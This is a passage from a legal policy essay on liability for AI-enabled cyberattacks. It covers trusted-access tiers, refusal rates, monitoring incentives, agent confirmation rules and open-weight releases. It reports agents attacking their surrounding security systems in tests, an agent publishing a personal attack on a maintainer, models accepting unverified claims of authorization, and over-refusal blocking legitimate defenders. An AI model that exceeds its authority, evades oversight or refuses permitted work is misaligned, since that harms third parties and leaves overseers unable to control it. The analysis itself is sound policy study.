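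OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a program in which approved customers meet fewer refusals when they analyze malicious software, look for flaws or test repairs. In May, the program's safeguards still blocked stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

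By August OpenAI had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
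|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the result because the model itself still refuses these requests after OpenAI removes the filters. Red changes it greatly, so approving the wrong customer for Red could lead to serious harm. OpenAI monitors approved accounts and, since September, has required individual members to use hardware security keys. The keys make it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account, which identity checks alone would not prevent.

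Export-style rules would reward these checks, and a court hearing a negligence claim would probably treat them as good evidence of care. But the checks also give the provider information about the customer. If an applicant's answers contain an obvious red flag and OpenAI approves him anyway, a victim has a better negligent entrustment claim than she would against a company that asked nothing. The law can avoid punishing the more careful company by requiring every provider to make basic checks before removing safeguards.

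The program's contract makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties, and the usual limit on the customer's liability doesn't apply. This gives a large security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it does little to deter an extortionist with a fake company and no assets. It also doesn't reduce what OpenAI may owe the victim.

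Vetting a customer also doesn't establish that the target's owner has agreed to the test. In an example OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to try an exploit on a live website, although the request contained no evidence of the owner's permission. Vetting makes permission more likely, but an honest tester can mistype an address, and a dishonest employee can choose an unauthorized target.

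### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Filters don't catch everything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of methods for getting around the company's cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and the newer Astra refused 91.5 percent. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and a persistent attacker can keep trying. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across attempts, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

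Monitoring creates evidence that victims can use. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort suits discourages developers from testing for risks, investigating them and disclosing what they find. A developer can use its investigations to show that it was careful, but the same records may help a victim prove causation or show that the developer knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have similar incentives, but regulators often require them to test and report.

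Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year with a provider's agent, and each successful attack costs its victim $100,000. For $10 million, the provider could run a monitoring system that flags 800 of the attempts. The provider's staff would stop 600 of those in time and carelessly miss the other 200. The 200 unflagged attacks would also succeed. Suppose, too, that courts award full compensation whenever the provider is liable.

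| | Provider's cost if liable only for flagged attacks | Provider's cost if also liable for attacks it should have caught | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | $30 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Doesn't monitor | $0 | $80 million | $100 million |

If the provider is liable only for attacks it flagged, it saves $30 million by not monitoring but leaves society $50 million worse off. If it is also liable for the 800 attacks that careful monitoring would have stopped, monitoring is much cheaper for it than not monitoring.

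Real companies check their records more often than this example suggests. Anthropic, for instance, searched its test records and told two organizations about break-ins they hadn't noticed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse, probably because they care about safety and their reputations. But no victim of a cyberattack is known to have sued them for damages, so their openness has had little legal consequence so far. They may disclose less if victims start quoting the reports in lawsuits.

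Strict liability would only partly remove a provider's incentive to hide or avoid evidence. The provider would no longer need to hide evidence of carelessness to avoid ordinary damages, but it would have more reason to avoid evidence that its agent took part in an attack. As Ramakrishnan points out, that evidence could be enough to make the provider pay.

### Making ignorance expensive

Even without a new statute, courts in negligence cases can reduce providers' incentive not to look for misuse by asking what a reasonably careful provider would have discovered. But providers would learn what monitoring was reasonable only after an attack, and might respond by collecting far more private information than they need. A legislature could set a narrower duty in advance. For example, it could require companies that host agents to look for signs of unauthorized break-ins and review serious flags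 within a few hours.

A company also needs to be able to investigate its failures without its analysis becoming evidence in the victim's lawsuit. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a useful precedent from medicine. It protects certain analyses of medical errors from use in lawsuits, but not the patient's original records. A similar law for agents could protect an engineer's report on why reviewers missed a flag, while still letting the victim obtain the flag, the logs and the time at which anyone opened them. Protecting the logs as well would make reporting easier, but it would often leave the victim unable to prove her case.

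Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to hire competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for that failure, or if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. The last proposal would encourage companies to adopt each other's improvements, but they might also copy a competitor's excessive filters to be safe. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would be enough, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

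Outside evaluators already do some of this work, but mostly with the companies' consent. OpenAI gave American and British government testers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent groups couldn't fully test Fable 5 when Anthropic released it, because its filters blocked some of their questions or sent them to the weaker model. Some groups also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all users' prompts and answers for 30 days, which helps to detect attackers. A legal right of access for evaluators could solve both problems if it included versions without filters and kept their questions confidential.

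### The people whom safeguards block

When a provider refuses to help an honest security tester, she usually has no legal claim against it. If criminals later exploit the flaw she would have found, their victim will probably never learn about the refusal. Tort law therefore puts more pressure on providers to block dangerous requests than to answer useful ones.

This caution has already hindered defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, commercial models refused to help the company analyze the attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might pause legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Tiered access helps established companies most. A volunteer who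 maintains free software may find an equally serious flaw but have no employer to vouch for her.

There is a good argument for accepting some of these errors at first. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public would not have received Fable without its filters and would have had to use the weaker Opus for everything. Blocking 5 percent of sessions is better than that. The argument weakens as a provider learns which requests it can safely allow, as Anthropic did when it let every user of Fable 5.1 search for flaws in code.

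Negligence law, unlike strict liability, weighs the work a filter blocks against the harm it prevents. A court should therefore not treat every successful attack as proof that the filter was too weak. An appeal to a human reviewer would help people the filter had misjudged, but only if they knew about the refusal. Anthropic first planned to make Fable less effective at some AI research without telling the user. According to Simon Willison, a software developer, Anthropic apologized after an outcry and made the restriction visible.

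Monitoring can also lead to mistaken bans and police referrals, so the law should require more evidence for those steps than for a brief pause.

### Asking before the agent acts

Filters examine requests, but a provider can also limit what an agent does after it has accepted one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a *Reasonable Agent Standard* for developers. It has four requirements:

- **Confirmation:** before an action that is irreversible, affects a third party or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent describes the action and waits for approval.
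- **Honesty about uncertainty:** the agent shows its sources and doubts when a person may rely on its advice.
- **Checks during the task:** the system checks from time to time that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- **Logs:** the company that controls the records keeps tamper-evident accounts of instructions, actions and approvals.

Yao discusses an agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had allowed it to write blog posts and hadn't read this one before it was published. Requiring the operator to confirm each post could have prevented the attack, since the operator would have seen it first. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already require approval before some technical actions. Yao would extend such checks to actions that could harm outsiders, even when technically routine.

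This would have done little to protect the clinic, because its attacker wanted to break in and would have clicked "yes." In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human operators did approve the important steps. For directed attacks, permission has to come from the target's owner. An agent could ask the owner to place a short code on the server before it tests anything there, much as website owners prove control of a domain when they apply for a security certificate. This would inconvenience some testers, but the agent would no longer have to rely on its user's claim of permission. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

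Checks during a task are most useful when nobody ordered an attack. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether agents would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI still planned to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and to stop it automatically if it appeared to exceed its authority. Because an agent that behaves well in a simulation may not do so elsewhere, a negligence rule would reward adding these checks.

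Yao also thinks a user who knowingly turns off confirmation should bear more of the blame. That is a fair way to divide blame between the user and the provider, but a stranger shouldn't lose compensation because the user clicked a waiver. Yao partly agrees and would not let a general waiver cover every legally serious action.

If logs are missing or selective, Yao would let a court presume that they were unfavorable to the company that controlled them, or make that company disprove the victim's case. Poor records would then hurt the company instead of helping it, as they usually do. The rule needs a time limit, since keeping every conversation forever would endanger users' privacy. Anthropic deletes most of the data it keeps from its strongest models after 30 days, which may be too soon for a clinic that discovers a break-in months later. Keeping only the records of serious flags for a year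 or two would be a sensible compromise. Companies that conduct cyber operations for the US government could also have their agents hit the wrong target, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recommends tamper-proof logs and real-time monitoring for them.

### Complaints and notice

A complaints channel for victims costs little, but a provider that opens one will receive letters like Jane Doe's and then find it hard to plead ignorance. If the law imposes a duty only after a complaint arrives, a company can reduce its exposure by making itself difficult to reach. Requiring the channel would remedy this. US copyright law already requires online services to name a contact for complaints if they want protection from certain claims, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to accept requests to remove intimate images published without consent. A comparable rule for agents could require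 an address for urgent reports from people under attack and a reply from a person within hours.

A victim also has to know which provider to contact. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that agency law addresses whether outsiders know whom an agent is acting for, a question computer science has largely neglected. Their subject is online commerce, but a label identifying an agent's provider would help a hacked company too. Criminals who run commands from their own computers could remove the label, so it would work best for agents that browse or act entirely from the provider's servers.

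Providers have even less reason to notify victims, since a notice may tell someone whom to sue. The special terms of OpenAI's trusted-access program require customers to report misuse to OpenAI immediately, but they don't require anyone to tell the person attacked. The Hugging Face case exposed a similar gap in incident-reporting laws. A statute could require providers to promptly notify any victim they can identify, and prevent the victim from using the notice itself as an admission of fault. The victim could still use the logs to prove her case. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for silence, which would give providers a reason to comply even if they expected to be sued.

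### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor the users, ban an attacker or pause an agent. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore has to exercise nearly all its care before release.

A careful developer would test the model with its refusals removed, because attackers can remove them. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models resisted extensive retraining on the missing subject. The method is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws would write poor code. Another option is to host the model for several months, study how criminals misuse it, and publish the weights only if the danger seems acceptable.

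If the law required hosted providers to monitor but required nothing before release, it would favor publishing weights, which is harder to control. It would also strengthen the incentive Ramakrishnan identified, since publishing weights already makes causation harder to prove. Courts could respond by applying stricter scrutiny to the decision to publish and accepting weaker proof of causation from victims when the developer was clearly careless.

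A near-ban on publishing capable models would go too far because defenders sometimes need them. Hugging Face, for example, had to use a downloadable model to investigate the attack on its servers. The decision to publish should depend mainly on how much a new model adds to what attackers can do with the models they can already get. If it adds little, publishing it may be reasonable even if it could help with a break-in, but publishing the first model able to attack well-defended networks on its own would need a much better justification.

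### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

Suppose a security company builds an agent on a provider's model and sells network tests to hospitals. The company knows which hospitals have hired it and which machines it may test. The provider knows more about the model's weaknesses and can compare suspicious activity across thousands of customers, so neither can do the other's job well.

The EU's AI Act divides duties among those who provide models, those who provide complete systems and those who deploy them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make the gaps in knowledge between these companies more serious. They also think that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of responsibility spread across many companies. The security company may learn from a manual that an agent sometimes leaves its assigned network, but the manual won't stop the agent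 when that happens.

A better division gives each duty to the company that can carry it out. The provider should train and test the model, detect attacks across accounts and cut off an agent that appears to be breaking in. The deployer should check that the target has given permission, restrict the agent to the agreed machines and protect the agent's credentials. Whoever controls the logs should preserve them, and each company should quickly tell the other about an attack. If the deployer has removed the provider's safeguards or hidden what its customers are doing, it should bear most of the loss.

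The provider and the deployer can agree by contract on who finally pays, as OpenAI does with its approved customers, but the victim wasn't part of that agreement. If both companies were careless and the deployer is insolvent, the fairer rule is to let the victim recover in full from the provider, which chose to do business with the deployer and could have required it to carry insurance. The provider can then try to recover the deployer's share. This rule would make it harder for small deployers to get access, which is a real drawback, but under the opposite rule providers could avoid liability by selling their most dangerous capabilities through companies with no money.
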